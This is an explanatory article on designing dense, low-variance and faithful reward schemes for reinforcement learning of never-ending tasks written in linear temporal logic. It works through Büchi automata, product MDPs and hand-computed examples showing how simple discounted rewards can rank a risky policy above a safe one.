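# Dense and low-variance reward schemes in reinforcement learning and their trade-offs

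## How an agent learns from rewards, and how an endless task is written down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, but it is not shown the right action. A learning algorithm gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use this method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models that solve mathematics problems.

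A reward scheme is the rule that determines which events earn reward, how much they earn, and how later rewards weigh against sooner ones. The designers of a chess program, for example, can give a single reward for winning the game. That reward is sparse, and the algorithm gets no feedback until the last move. They can instead give a small reward for every captured piece. Those rewards are dense, but the program may learn to capture pieces and still lose. Luck can also make the same way of playing earn a lot in one game and nothing in the next, in which case the algorithm needs many games to tell good play from luck.

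Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, call for a reward scheme that gives dense rewards with low variance (little influence from luck), works with existing algorithms unchanged, and ensures that earning the most reward means doing the task. They study tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building. Comparing schemes for such tasks first requires an account of how an algorithm learns from rewards and an exact way to state a task that has no last step.

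### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

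A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

An episode is one run from a starting state to some end, after which the environment resets and the next run begins. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, where each further step of delay costs one more factor of γ:

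return = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Suppose three steps bring rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Without discounting it would be 3.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run goes on forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting also sets how much the distant future counts. A reward of 1 fifty steps ahead adds about 0.005 to the return at γ = 0.9, and about 0.6 at γ = 0.99. So choosing γ for technical convenience also changes, at least a little, which behaviour has the highest return.

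### Learning from one step, and learning from a whole episode

Q-learning is probably the best-known algorithm for finding a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm changes that one entry:

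new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · best Q in s′)

"Best Q in s′" is the highest entry among the actions available in s′. The learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the learning target, which is the expression in the last bracket.

Suppose the old entry is 2, the step brings a reward of 1, the highest entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35. Most of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in its current state. With a small probability ε, it picks an action at random instead, because otherwise it might never find out that another action is better.

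The 5 in that example is itself an estimate from the table, possibly a bad one, rather than reward the agent has collected. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends, add up the return that actually followed, and move the entry being updated towards that total. Gammelli and colleagues discuss this second approach as Monte Carlo methods.

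Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C, and the only reward is a 1 for the step out of C, which ends the episode. All entries start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. In the first episode, Q-learning changes only the entry for C, to 0.5, because the steps out of A and B brought no reward and led to states with entries of 0. The entry for B first changes in the second episode, and the entry for A in the third, when it reaches about 0.10. A method that uses whole-episode returns raises the entry for A to 0.405 after one episode and to 0.71 after three. The true value is 0.81.

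That chain favours whole-episode returns because nothing in it is random. In a long and noisy episode, the return includes the randomness of every step, while the Q-learning target includes the randomness of one step plus any error in the next entry. Whole-episode methods also have to wait for the episode to end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, favours bootstrapping methods such as Q-learning, describing them as usually faster and able to learn during a run.

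Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries in Q-learning converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. This pace means that the rates sum to infinity, so the entries can recover from any starting values, while the squares of the rates have a finite sum, so the noise dies down. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both conditions. With γ equal to 1, the guarantee no longer holds, and the entries can converge to wrong values or fail to converge.

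A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a function with parameters, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After a batch of runs, the method changes the parameters so that actions that led to high returns become more probable and actions that led to low returns become less probable.

### A task with no last step

A chess game ends with a known result, but a robot told to keep returning to its charger and never enter a danger zone has a task that never ends. No finite record of its behaviour can show whether it meets the first requirement, because a robot that has visited the charger a thousand times may stop tomorrow, and one that has been idle for a week may start again. Only a violation of the second requirement can be identified at a definite moment, when the robot enters the danger zone.

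Some researchers make the task finite by setting a limit, such as ten visits within a thousand steps, but this changes the task, and the numbers are arbitrary. Training programs, including the one Hahn and colleagues use for their experiments, do split experience into episodes of bounded length, but they do this to help the algorithm, and the task itself remains infinite.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, can state such tasks exactly. It is a notation for properties of infinite sequences of events, which *PlatoLTL* (2026) traces to work by Pnueli in 1977. Its formulas start from simple facts that hold or fail at each moment, such as "charger" (the robot has just arrived at the charger) and "danger" (it has just been in the danger zone). They combine these facts with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and a few operators for time:

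- X φ holds if φ holds at the next moment.
- ψ U φ, read "ψ until φ", holds if φ comes true at some moment, now or later, and ψ holds at every moment before that.
- F φ, "finally φ", holds if φ comes true now or at some later moment.
- G φ, "globally φ", holds if φ is true now and at every later moment.

The robot's instruction becomes

(G ¬danger) ∧ (G F charger)

The left half of the formula requires that danger never occurs. The right half, G F charger, requires that at every moment a charger visit lies now or ahead. This can only be true if the visits never stop, so G F means "infinitely often". In the reverse order, F G charger would require the charger event to hold at every step from some moment on. G F charger also sets no rate, so a robot that charges every hundred steps forever satisfies it as fully as one that charges every other step.

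LTL can express much more than patrols. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, lists other uses, including reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, sequences of conditional tasks, and periodic tasks.

### A Büchi automaton as referee

A learning algorithm cannot do much with a formula. It needs something that follows the run step by step and flags progress, and a Büchi automaton does this job. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a list of transitions between them. At each step it reads a label, the facts that hold at that moment, and takes a transition that fits the label. Some of the transitions are accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Some authors mark accepting states instead of accepting transitions, which makes no difference to the idea.)

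The automaton for the charger task needs only two states, "safe" and "broken", and starts in "safe". While it is in "safe", there are three cases:

- The label is "charger": it stays in "safe", and this transition is accepting.
- The label is empty: it stays in "safe", and the transition is not accepting.
- The label is "danger": it moves to "broken".

No transition leads back from "broken", and no transition from it is accepting. A run therefore contains infinitely many accepting transitions exactly when the robot reaches the charger infinitely often and never enters the danger zone.

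The Büchi rule suits rewards because it requires only one kind of event to keep happening. Earlier work used Rabin automata, whose rule consists of pairs of lists of transitions. For at least one pair, a run must take transitions from one list infinitely often and transitions from the other only finitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world in which some policy completes the task with probability 1, but rewards based on either of the automaton's two pairs favour a policy that does not.

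### Putting environment and automaton together

The agent's observations have to include the automaton's state. One example environment has two states, a hall and a charger. From the hall, a robot can take the short cut or the road. The short cut brings it to the charger with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the robot slides into the danger zone and somebody carries it back to the hall. The road is clear half the time, and the robot reaches the charger. The other half, the road is blocked and the robot stays in the hall, unharmed. From the charger, it can only return to the hall.

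The product of the environment and the automaton is a new MDP in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The environment determines the transition probabilities. The automaton reads the label of each move and determines the next automaton state and whether the transition is accepting.

| State | Action | Probability | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall, safe | short cut | 0.9 | charger, safe | yes |
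| hall, safe | short cut | 0.1 | hall, broken | no |
| hall, safe | road | 0.5 | charger, safe | yes |
| hall, safe | road | 0.5 | hall, safe | no |
| charger, safe | leave | 1 | hall, safe | no |
| hall, broken | short cut | 0.9 | charger, broken | no |
| hall, broken | short cut | 0.1 | hall, broken | no |
| hall, broken | road | 0.5 | charger, broken | no |
| hall, broken | road | 0.5 | hall, broken | no |
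| charger, broken | leave | 1 | hall, broken | no |

The robot's drive from hall to charger appears four times in the table, but it is an accepting transition only in the two rows that start from "safe". The drives that start from "broken" look the same in the building but have a different history. The automaton's state records exactly as much of that history as the task requires.

This is also why a simple algorithm can handle tasks that need memory. A robot that must keep visiting both the charger and the mailroom has to keep track, in the hall, of which comes next. In the product, that information is part of the current state. Hahn and colleagues recall from earlier work that, with a suitable automaton, some policy that looks only at the current product state reaches the highest possible probability of success. Q-learning can therefore pick one best action per state without lowering the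 achievable probability. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) translates the formula into an automaton, forms the product and runs Q-learning on the pairs. The program does not need the table of probabilities in advance, because it can run the automaton alongside the environment and pass the automaton one label per step.

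Combining the environment with the automaton enlarges the state space. In the experiments of Hahn and colleagues, a grid of 25 cells and an automaton of three states give a product of 75 states. A traffic network with 122 states and an automaton with 13 give 462, far fewer than the 1,586 possible pairs, presumably because most pairs never occur.

### Traps

The lower half of the table is a trap, a part of the product from which no sequence of actions leads to an accepting transition. A robot in "broken" can keep charging its battery but will never again make progress on the task. Here the trap exists because the robot has permanently violated a rule, but a trap can also be physical, such as a pit with no way out.

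Traps matter because, in a finite product, a run under a fixed policy that looks only at the current state eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If that set contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often with probability 1; otherwise, the run takes no more accepting transitions. The probability of doing the task is therefore the probability of entering a set that contains an accepting transition, however many such transitions the run took before.

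If the robot always takes the road, it reaches the charger infinitely often and never meets danger, so it does the task with probability 1. If it always takes the short cut, its probability of surviving n attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after ten attempts, below 0.00003 after a hundred, and approaches 0 as n grows. The robot will have visited the charger a fair number of times before it slides, but those visits don't count towards the task.

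### Why the automaton must not need to see the future

Each label fixes the charger automaton's next move, but some tasks have no Büchi automaton with this property. One example, from Bozkurt and colleagues, is F G a ∨ F G b, "stay in room a for good from some moment on, or in room b". Its automaton must at some moment commit to one of the rooms, and the product turns this guess into an extra action that the agent cannot undo until the next episode. Guessing is harmless as long as the past gives enough information to guess correctly. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) shows a harmful case, an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before it arrives. If a fair coin picks the letters, the guesses fail with probability 1. The product then gives a success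 probability of 0 when the true probability is 1, and no reward scheme built on that product can correct the error. The paper calls an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best achievable probability in the product equals the best achievable probability of the task itself. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are the standard choice. In the form that *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes, such an automaton makes at most one free jump, into a part that contains all the accepting states and where each label fixes the next move. The usual constructions work for every LTL formula and yield automata that are good for MDPs.

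## What a good reward scheme must do

Hahn and colleagues require a reward scheme to be faithful and effective. A scheme is faithful if a policy that earns the most reward also has the highest probability of doing the task. It is effective if common algorithms learn such a policy quickly and reliably. Dense rewards, low variance and compatibility with off-the-shelf algorithms such as Q-learning are meant to make a scheme effective.

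### The patrol task

These criteria are easier to compare on a task small enough to work out by hand. A robot patrols a building forever and succeeds each time it completes a check. At the start it chooses one of two routes and can never switch.

- The risky route leads with probability 0.9 to a loop where the robot succeeds at every step. With probability 0.1 it leads to a trap.
- The safe route always leads to a loop where the robot succeeds at every second step, the first included.

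The choice takes no time, so step 1 is spent in a loop or in the trap. The task is to succeed infinitely often. The risky route achieves this with probability 0.9 and the safe route with probability 1, so the safe route is better, even though its successes are less frequent.

This patrol task follows an example that Hahn and colleagues call "riskReward". They make the same point with more extreme numbers in their earlier paper on omega-regular objectives, where a policy guaranteed to succeed every ten steps is better than one with a 0.5 probability of succeeding at every step and a 0.5 probability of never succeeding.

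The most obvious scheme for such a task is the simple reward, which gives +1 for every accepting transition (here, every success) and 0 otherwise. It uses a single discount factor γ.

### Faithfulness

Most schemes have a parameter, such as γ, that the designer sets just below 1. Such a scheme is faithful if, for every finite environment, there is a threshold below 1 such that, at every parameter value above it, all policies that maximise the expected reward also maximise the probability of doing the task. The threshold can differ between environments. Designers who do not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate it, so in practice they pick a value very close to 1.

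A faithful scheme doesn't have to give every acceptable behavior the highest reward. If the patrol robot had two safe loops, one faster than the other, a scheme that gave more reward for the faster loop could still be faithful.

If a reward scheme is not faithful, better learning makes the outcome worse. The algorithm settles more firmly on the wrong policy as it approaches the maximum reward, so more training doesn't help.

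In a small environment, researchers can check faithfulness by comparing each policy's expected return with its probability of doing the task. Hahn and colleagues passed the learned policies to a model checker, which calculates exact probabilities from a full description of the environment. A good result does not prove that the scheme is faithful, because the learned policy may not be the one that maximises reward.

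A proof has to cover all policies. Bozkurt and colleagues use the fact that a finite product has only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state, so there is a smallest positive difference d between two of their success probabilities. If every policy's expected return is within d/2 of its success probability, a policy with a lower success probability can never have a higher expected return than one with a higher success probability. In the patrol task d is 0.1, so errors below 0.05 would be harmless.

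### Dense rewards

The simplest measure of density is the share of steps that bring a reward. Under the simple reward, the share is 50% on the safe route. On the risky route it averages 90%, because nine runs in ten bring a reward at every step and the rest bring none. A robot that picks its route by coin toss gets a reward at 70% of its steps on average.

Sparse rewards slow learning because most steps give the algorithm nothing to learn from. If all entries in a Q-learning table start at 0, they stay at 0 until the first reward arrives, and until then the table gives the agent no basis for preferring one action over another. The share of steps that provide something to learn from depends on the policy, so it is most useful to measure it on an untrained agent. A robot that wanders at random through a large building may take thousands of steps between successes, even if the scheme rewards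 every success.

The share also doesn't measure whether the rewards carry any information. A scheme that gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, is as dense as possible but doesn't help the agent learn which actions are better.

### Low variance

One can measure variance by running a fixed policy many times and calculating the standard deviation of the return. For the simple reward at γ = 0.99, the safe route always returns about 50.3, so the standard deviation is 0. The risky route returns 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 30.

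An algorithm that learns from whole episodes has to average out this luck. The average over n runs has a standard deviation of 30/√n, so reducing it to 1 takes about 900 runs. If the returns had half the standard deviation, 225 runs would be enough. The standard deviation matters only relative to the difference in expected return between policies, since multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both by ten.

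For Q-learning, what matters is the noise in a single learning target, not in the whole return. Suppose an episode is ten coin tosses, and each head gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the return has a standard deviation of about 1.58, but the target for one toss has a standard deviation of only 0.5 if the entries for the later tosses are correct. In the patrol task the two measures agree because all the randomness is in the first step. With correct entries, the target for the risky route is either 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 or 0.

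The learning rate α determines how much this noise affects the table's entries. If α is constant and the targets have a standard deviation of σ, the entry keeps fluctuating around its mean with a standard deviation of σ · √(α / (2 − α)). For the risky route, that is about 6.9 at α = 0.1 and about 0.7 at α = 0.001. But the smaller rate needs about a hundred times as many updates to correct a bad starting value, so reducing the noise this way slows learning.

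Bozkurt and colleagues describe a robot that moves through a grid and sometimes slips sideways. From two of the cells, a slip can take it into an unsafe state. The return from those cells is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. After 100,000 episodes, their estimates for those cells still contained errors, which they attribute to the variance of the return.

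Noise also makes Q-learning overestimate action values, because each target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. Bootstrapping then carries this overestimate back to earlier states. Hahn and colleagues point out that high-variance rewards make the bias worse.

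Low variance here means that a single policy's reward depends little on luck. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between good and bad behaviour, and in language model training, too little variance in reward between answers to the same question slows learning.

### Off-the-shelf algorithms

The last criterion is a practical one, how much code has to change to use the reward scheme. Hahn and colleagues want users to be able to apply the newest algorithms quickly and easily.

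The simple reward needs no change to the learning algorithm. The simulator already runs the automaton alongside the environment, so it can return a reward of 1 for an accepting transition and 0 for any other. Adding a state to the environment is almost as easy, since the algorithm treats the new state like any other.

Changing how the algorithm discounts is harder. Bozkurt and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere. This takes a one-line edit in a hand-written Q-learning program, but a library that stores the discount factor as a single constant may need changes everywhere each algorithm uses it.

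### How the simple reward picks the wrong route

On the patrol task, the simple reward is dense and needs no new code, but it ranks the two routes the wrong way round.

| Route | Probability of doing the task | Share of steps with reward | Expected return at γ = 0.99 | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 0.9 | 90% | 90 | 30 |
| safe | 1 | 50% | 50.3 | 0 |

The risky route earns 1/(1 − γ) with probability 0.9. The safe route earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which is 1/(1 − γ²). Since 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the risky route earns more exactly when

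0.9 · (1 + γ) > 1

which holds for every γ above 1/9. Moving γ closer to 1, the usual advice for tasks with a long future, makes no difference to the ranking.

A γ below 1/9 gives the right answer here only because the first step then outweighs all later steps combined. If the safe loop started with an empty step and first succeeded at step 2, it would earn γ/(1 − γ²), and the risky route would earn more at every γ.

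Multiplying each return by (1 − γ) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. As γ approaches 1, the scaled return of the risky route stays at 0.9, while that of the safe route approaches 0.5. Each limit is the probability of reaching the loop times the number of successes per step in it. Only the probability matters for the task, but the return also depends on how fast the loop is. An average reward per step has the same limits and fails in the same way. The error grows as the safe loop gets slower. In the example with a guaranteed success every ten steps, the safe policy has an unscaled return of about 10.5 at γ = 0.99, while the policy that fails half the time has a return of 50.

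### Rewards from Rabin automata

Researchers made this mistake twice, first with Rabin automata. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Sadigh, Kim and colleagues turned each of the automaton's pairs of lists into a reward function. The function gave a positive reward for states that the run must visit infinitely often, a negative reward for states that it may visit only finitely often, and 0 for all others. They trained one policy per pair and then checked which policies did the task.

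Their main theorem concerns tasks that some policy can do with probability 1. They claimed that, for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward also does the task with probability 1, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They left open whether the method maximises the probability of doing the task when no policy can do it with probability 1.

In one of their experiments, a robot in a grid of 25 cells had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. With rewards of +500 and −500 and γ = 0.98, it learned a suitable policy in 600 trials of 200 steps. They also trained a controller for traffic lights at two intersections, a product with 11,840 states. The controller often met the specification in simulation, which a simple fixed timetable had not done.

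Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with the two-by-two grid world already mentioned. The robot starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are room a and room b, and the opposite corner is forbidden. In each cell the robot can rest or go, and "go" moves it to one of the two neighbouring cells, in the simplest version with probability 1/2 each. The robot must eventually stay in one of the two rooms forever, without ever entering the forbidden corner. It is certain to succeed if it goes once and then rests.

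The automaton has one pair for each room. Under the rewards for room a, a robot that lands in room b earns no positive reward by staying there, so the policy with the highest reward moves on. That move returns the robot to the start half the time and takes it into the forbidden corner the other half. Its probability x of settling in room a therefore satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/4 · x, which gives x = 2/3. The rewards for room b give the same probability. Training one policy per pair and keeping the better one therefore succeeds with probability 2/3, although 1 is possible.

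The method also fails with a single pair. For a task like the patrol, the list of states to avoid can be empty because the trap contains no successes. The negative reward then disappears, leaving only the simple reward.

The patrol task also shows where the proof goes wrong. Sadigh and colleagues compare a failing policy with a good one at a state inside the set where the failing policy gets stuck, and assume the good policy earns some reward from there. In the patrol task that state is the trap, from which every policy earns 0, and the good policy is better only because it never enters the trap.

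A designer could rewrite the automaton so that the trap carries a penalty at every step. At γ = 0.99, the risky route then earns 90 minus ten times the penalty, so the safe route earns more if the penalty is above about 4. But if the risky route led to the trap with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed about 48.7. The right penalty depends on the probability of reaching the trap, which the designer does not know. The automaton also cannot mark physical traps.

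### A constant discount with Büchi automata

Büchi automata removed the problem of choosing between pairs, but the return still depended on how fast the agent completed the loop. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros et al., 2019) uses an automaton that can have several accepting sets, all of which the run must visit infinitely often. The agent earns a fixed reward for visiting a set, then earns nothing for revisiting it until it has visited all the others. With only one accepting set, this is the same as the simple reward.

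The paper claims that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of doing the task. Its proof treats the discounted return as the success probability times a positive constant c. This would prove the claim if c were the same for every policy, but in the patrol task at γ = 0.99, c is 100 on the risky route and about 50.3 on the safe one.

A weaker theorem in the same paper is better supported. If some policy has a positive probability of doing the task, then so does the policy with the highest return, for γ close enough to 1. This is because a policy with no chance of doing the task has a finite expected number of successes, while the return of a policy with some chance grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Both routes in the patrol task have a positive probability of success, so the theorem cannot distinguish a probability of 0.9 from a probability of 1.

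In an appendix, Hasanbeig and colleagues reply to the counterexample of Hahn and colleagues. In the version they analyse, the safe route brings a success at every third step, starting with the third. For γ below 1, the safe route earns more only if

γ² / (1 + γ + γ²)

exceeds the success probability of the risky route. They concede that sometimes no γ below 1 satisfies this. In fact the fraction always stays below 1/3, so with a success probability of 0.9 there is no such γ.

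They then point out that their algorithm learns in episodes, so it also allows γ = 1. Both infinite sums diverge at that value, so they compare finite sums and find that the safe route has the larger one. However, they give each route the same number of rewards, although the safe route needs three times as many steps to collect them. If every episode lasts 300 steps, for example, a risky route that works with probability 0.9 earns 270 on average and the safe route earns 100. Q-learning also loses its convergence guarantee when γ = 1.

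### Why the constant discount often works anyway

Hahn and colleagues write that a constant discount, though not technically correct, "usually works and provides good results in practice". Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their reward scheme on a robot in a grid of 100 cells, which had to keep photographing a moving target and delivering the pictures to a user without hitting obstacles. After 260,000 episodes, or about half an hour of computing, the learned policy did this with probability 1. Their agent also learned to win a version of Pacman from a difficult starting position, where Q-learning with fixed rewards and no automaton had not found an optimal policy.

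Results like these are plausible because many dangers recur. The charger robot, for example, risks sliding into the danger zone each time it takes the short cut. At γ = 0.99, the simple reward gives the short cut an expected return of about 7.6 and the slower, safe road about 33.4. The road has the higher expected return for every γ above 8/9. A robot that keeps taking the short cut will eventually lose all its future rewards, and those rewards are worth more the closer γ is to 1.

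The patrol robot takes its risk only once. If it gets through, it collects rewards twice as fast forever, and a larger γ increases both this advantage and the loss from getting trapped. The simple reward is therefore reliable when every policy faster than the best one keeps risking failure, but unreliable when taking a risk once can lead to a permanently faster loop. An agent in an unknown environment cannot tell in advance which case it faces. In the experiments of Hahn and colleagues, Q-learning with the simple reward ended up on the safe route even on riskReward, but only because it had not converged to the policy that collects the most reward.

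## One reward at the end of the episode

The simplest reward scheme for tasks that finish gives the agent 1 if it has done the task by the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, with no rewards along the way. An example is training a language model with a reward only for a correct final answer. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success, so the scheme is faithful without requiring any threshold. It also works with any learning algorithm.

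The patrol task has no last step, so it needs a different scheme, such as the reachability reward in the next section, unless designers replace the task with a finite one. Suppose they stop the robot after 100 steps and give it a reward of 1 if it succeeded in the last two. The risky route then has an expected return of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the safe route always returns 1. This scheme ranks the routes correctly, unlike the simple reward, but the robot gets feedback on at most one step in a hundred.

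A discount factor would shrink both returns by the same factor here, because the reward always comes at step 100. But if success ends the episode early, discounting can favour speed over reliability. Suppose a short route reaches the goal at step 10 with probability 0.9, and a long route always reaches it at step 30. At γ = 0.99, the short route has an expected return of 0.82 and the long one 0.75. The long route has the higher expected return only when γ is above about 0.995.

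### Twenty choices and one winning sequence

The main drawback of the scheme is the wait for the first reward. Suppose a task has 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and only one sequence wins. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent choosing at random needs about a million episodes on average to win once. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never won.

If the state records all choices so far, Q-learning is only about halfway done when the agent first wins. That win changes only the Q-value of the last choice. The Q-value of the 19th choice changes when the agent next gets the first 19 choices right, which takes about half a million more episodes. The 18th takes another quarter of a million, and so on, so updating all 20 takes about two million episodes, including those before the first win. A method that uses whole-episode returns can raise all 20 values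 after the first win, but it takes just as long to get that win.

If the agent instead earned a reward for each correct choice, it would play its first perfect sequence in episode 21 on average, ignoring occasional random actions. Each episode is useful up to the first wrong guess, and the agent makes about 20 wrong guesses before finding all 20 correct choices. But designers can give that reward only if they already know the winning sequence.

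### Few winning actions, or a long delay

The 20-choice task is hard for two reasons, which Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. The first, spatial sparsity, is that few actions earn a high reward. The second, temporal sparsity, is that the reward comes only after many steps, so the agent has to work out which of its actions mattered.

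If the first choice alone decides the outcome of the 20-choice task, but the reward still comes after the twentieth, the task has only temporal sparsity. An agent that chooses at random earns the reward in half of its episodes, and a method that uses whole-episode returns can find the correct first choice within a few dozen episodes.

Vastola and Rajan study a task in which an agent pursues a target in a space of D dimensions. In each episode the agent picks M velocities, one per time step, and ends up wherever these movements add up to. Its reward for getting close is proportional to

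exp(−κ · distance² / 2)

where the distance is measured from its endpoint to the target. A large κ (kappa) makes the reward spatially sparse, since only endpoints within about 1/√κ of the target earn much. There is also a cost for high velocities. The agent learns an average velocity for each step using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and explores by adding random noise of a fixed size.

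In the simplest version, the target stays in the same place in every episode. Let d be the distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint, in units of an effective target size that combines the width of the reward with the exploration noise. If the cost of effort is negligible, the squared error E = d² changes over learning time τ (tau) according to

dE/dτ = −c · E · exp(−E/2)

where c does not depend on the error. The exponential factor reflects how rarely the agent hits the target from far away. Close to the target it is near 1, and the error shrinks quickly. Far away it is tiny, and learning almost stops. The time to reach the target from a distant start is roughly proportional to

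exp(d²/2) / d²

so a start at d = 6 takes nearly 9,000 times as long as a start at d = 4.

Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because each dimension adds to the squared error and makes the target harder to hit. If the initial error is 1 in every dimension, each extra dimension eventually multiplies the time by about 4. The number of steps M does not appear in the formula, and it also made no difference in simulations in one and two dimensions with 500 random seeds.

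Temporal sparsity still delays learning somewhat in this model. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked path, and only later straightens it to save effort. The second phase takes longer, but its error shrinks exponentially regardless of the number of steps.

Vastola and Rajan also find that the agent can avoid much of the slowdown by exploring widely when far from the target and less as it gets closer. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially, although it still grows exponentially with D. When the target varies a lot between episodes, learning can produce a similar effect without a planned schedule.

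These results fit the 20-choice task if each step counts as a dimension. In the pursuit task, a later movement can correct an earlier mistake, so extra steps do not make the target smaller. In the 20-choice task, every choice has to be correct, so each extra step halves the share of winning sequences.

For their result on delay, Vastola and Rajan assume an unlimited number of episodes and a learning rate that shrinks to match, so every update equals its average. With a finite number of episodes, the update for one step would be noisy, because the return also depends on the random movements at all the other steps. They also multiply the learning rate by M, so the average update for one step would stay the same as M grows, but the variance of that update would grow in proportion to M. In the pursuit task this noise averages out, because only the sum of the movements affects whether the agent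 hits the target. It would do more harm in a task where particular steps matter. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their model explains reward sparsity in all environments.

### What delay costs with real updates

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) covers difficulties that this model leaves out. It proves that the difficulty of learning can grow exponentially with the reward delay, for both bootstrapping and whole-episode methods.

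Q-learning passes a correction back one state at a time and multiplies it by the learning rate α each time. At α = 0.1, a correction has shrunk to a ten-billionth of its original size when it first reaches the tenth state back. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to make such corrections grows exponentially with the delay of the reward. But an agent that walks the same chain of states in every episode needs only about 1/α episodes per step of delay, or roughly 200 episodes for 20 steps at α = 0.1.

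Whole-episode methods suffer from variance, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of estimates it affects can also grow exponentially with the delay. Neither problem can appear in Vastola and Rajan's equations, because their agent does not bootstrap and its updates contain no noise.

RUDDER is a method for moving a delayed reward to the steps that caused it. After each step, an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, predicts the episode's final return. The step's new reward is the change in that prediction, starting from 0. If the predictions in a winning episode are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the four steps earn 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the original reward of 1. If the last prediction is wrong, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference.

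Every episode therefore keeps its total reward, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies stay the same. This holds even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions speed up learning less. In the ideal case, the expected sum of later rewards is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by the average reward that immediately follows it.

In one test of RUDDER, the agent had to defuse a bomb and then run away. Each step towards the bomb carried a small penalty and each step away a small reward. The large reward for visiting the bomb came only at the end of the episode, with probability 0.5. RUDDER learned this task faster than every method compared with it, and its lead grew with the delay. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the task to expose the weaknesses of bootstrapping. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and the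 standard algorithm in 23. If each game were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The improvement was larger on four games chosen for their delayed rewards.

Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads an episode's return evenly over its steps and another that fits the return using random parts of the episode. Redistribution does not shorten the wait for the first win in the 20-choice task, because every return before that win is 0.

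### A bonus that cancels out

Designers who know something about the task can guide the agent more by adding a bonus for progress, giving partial credit for partly satisfying a formula, or relabelling failed runs as successes at a different goal. A bonus of the right form leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does relabelling, at least in principle, but partial credit can change it.

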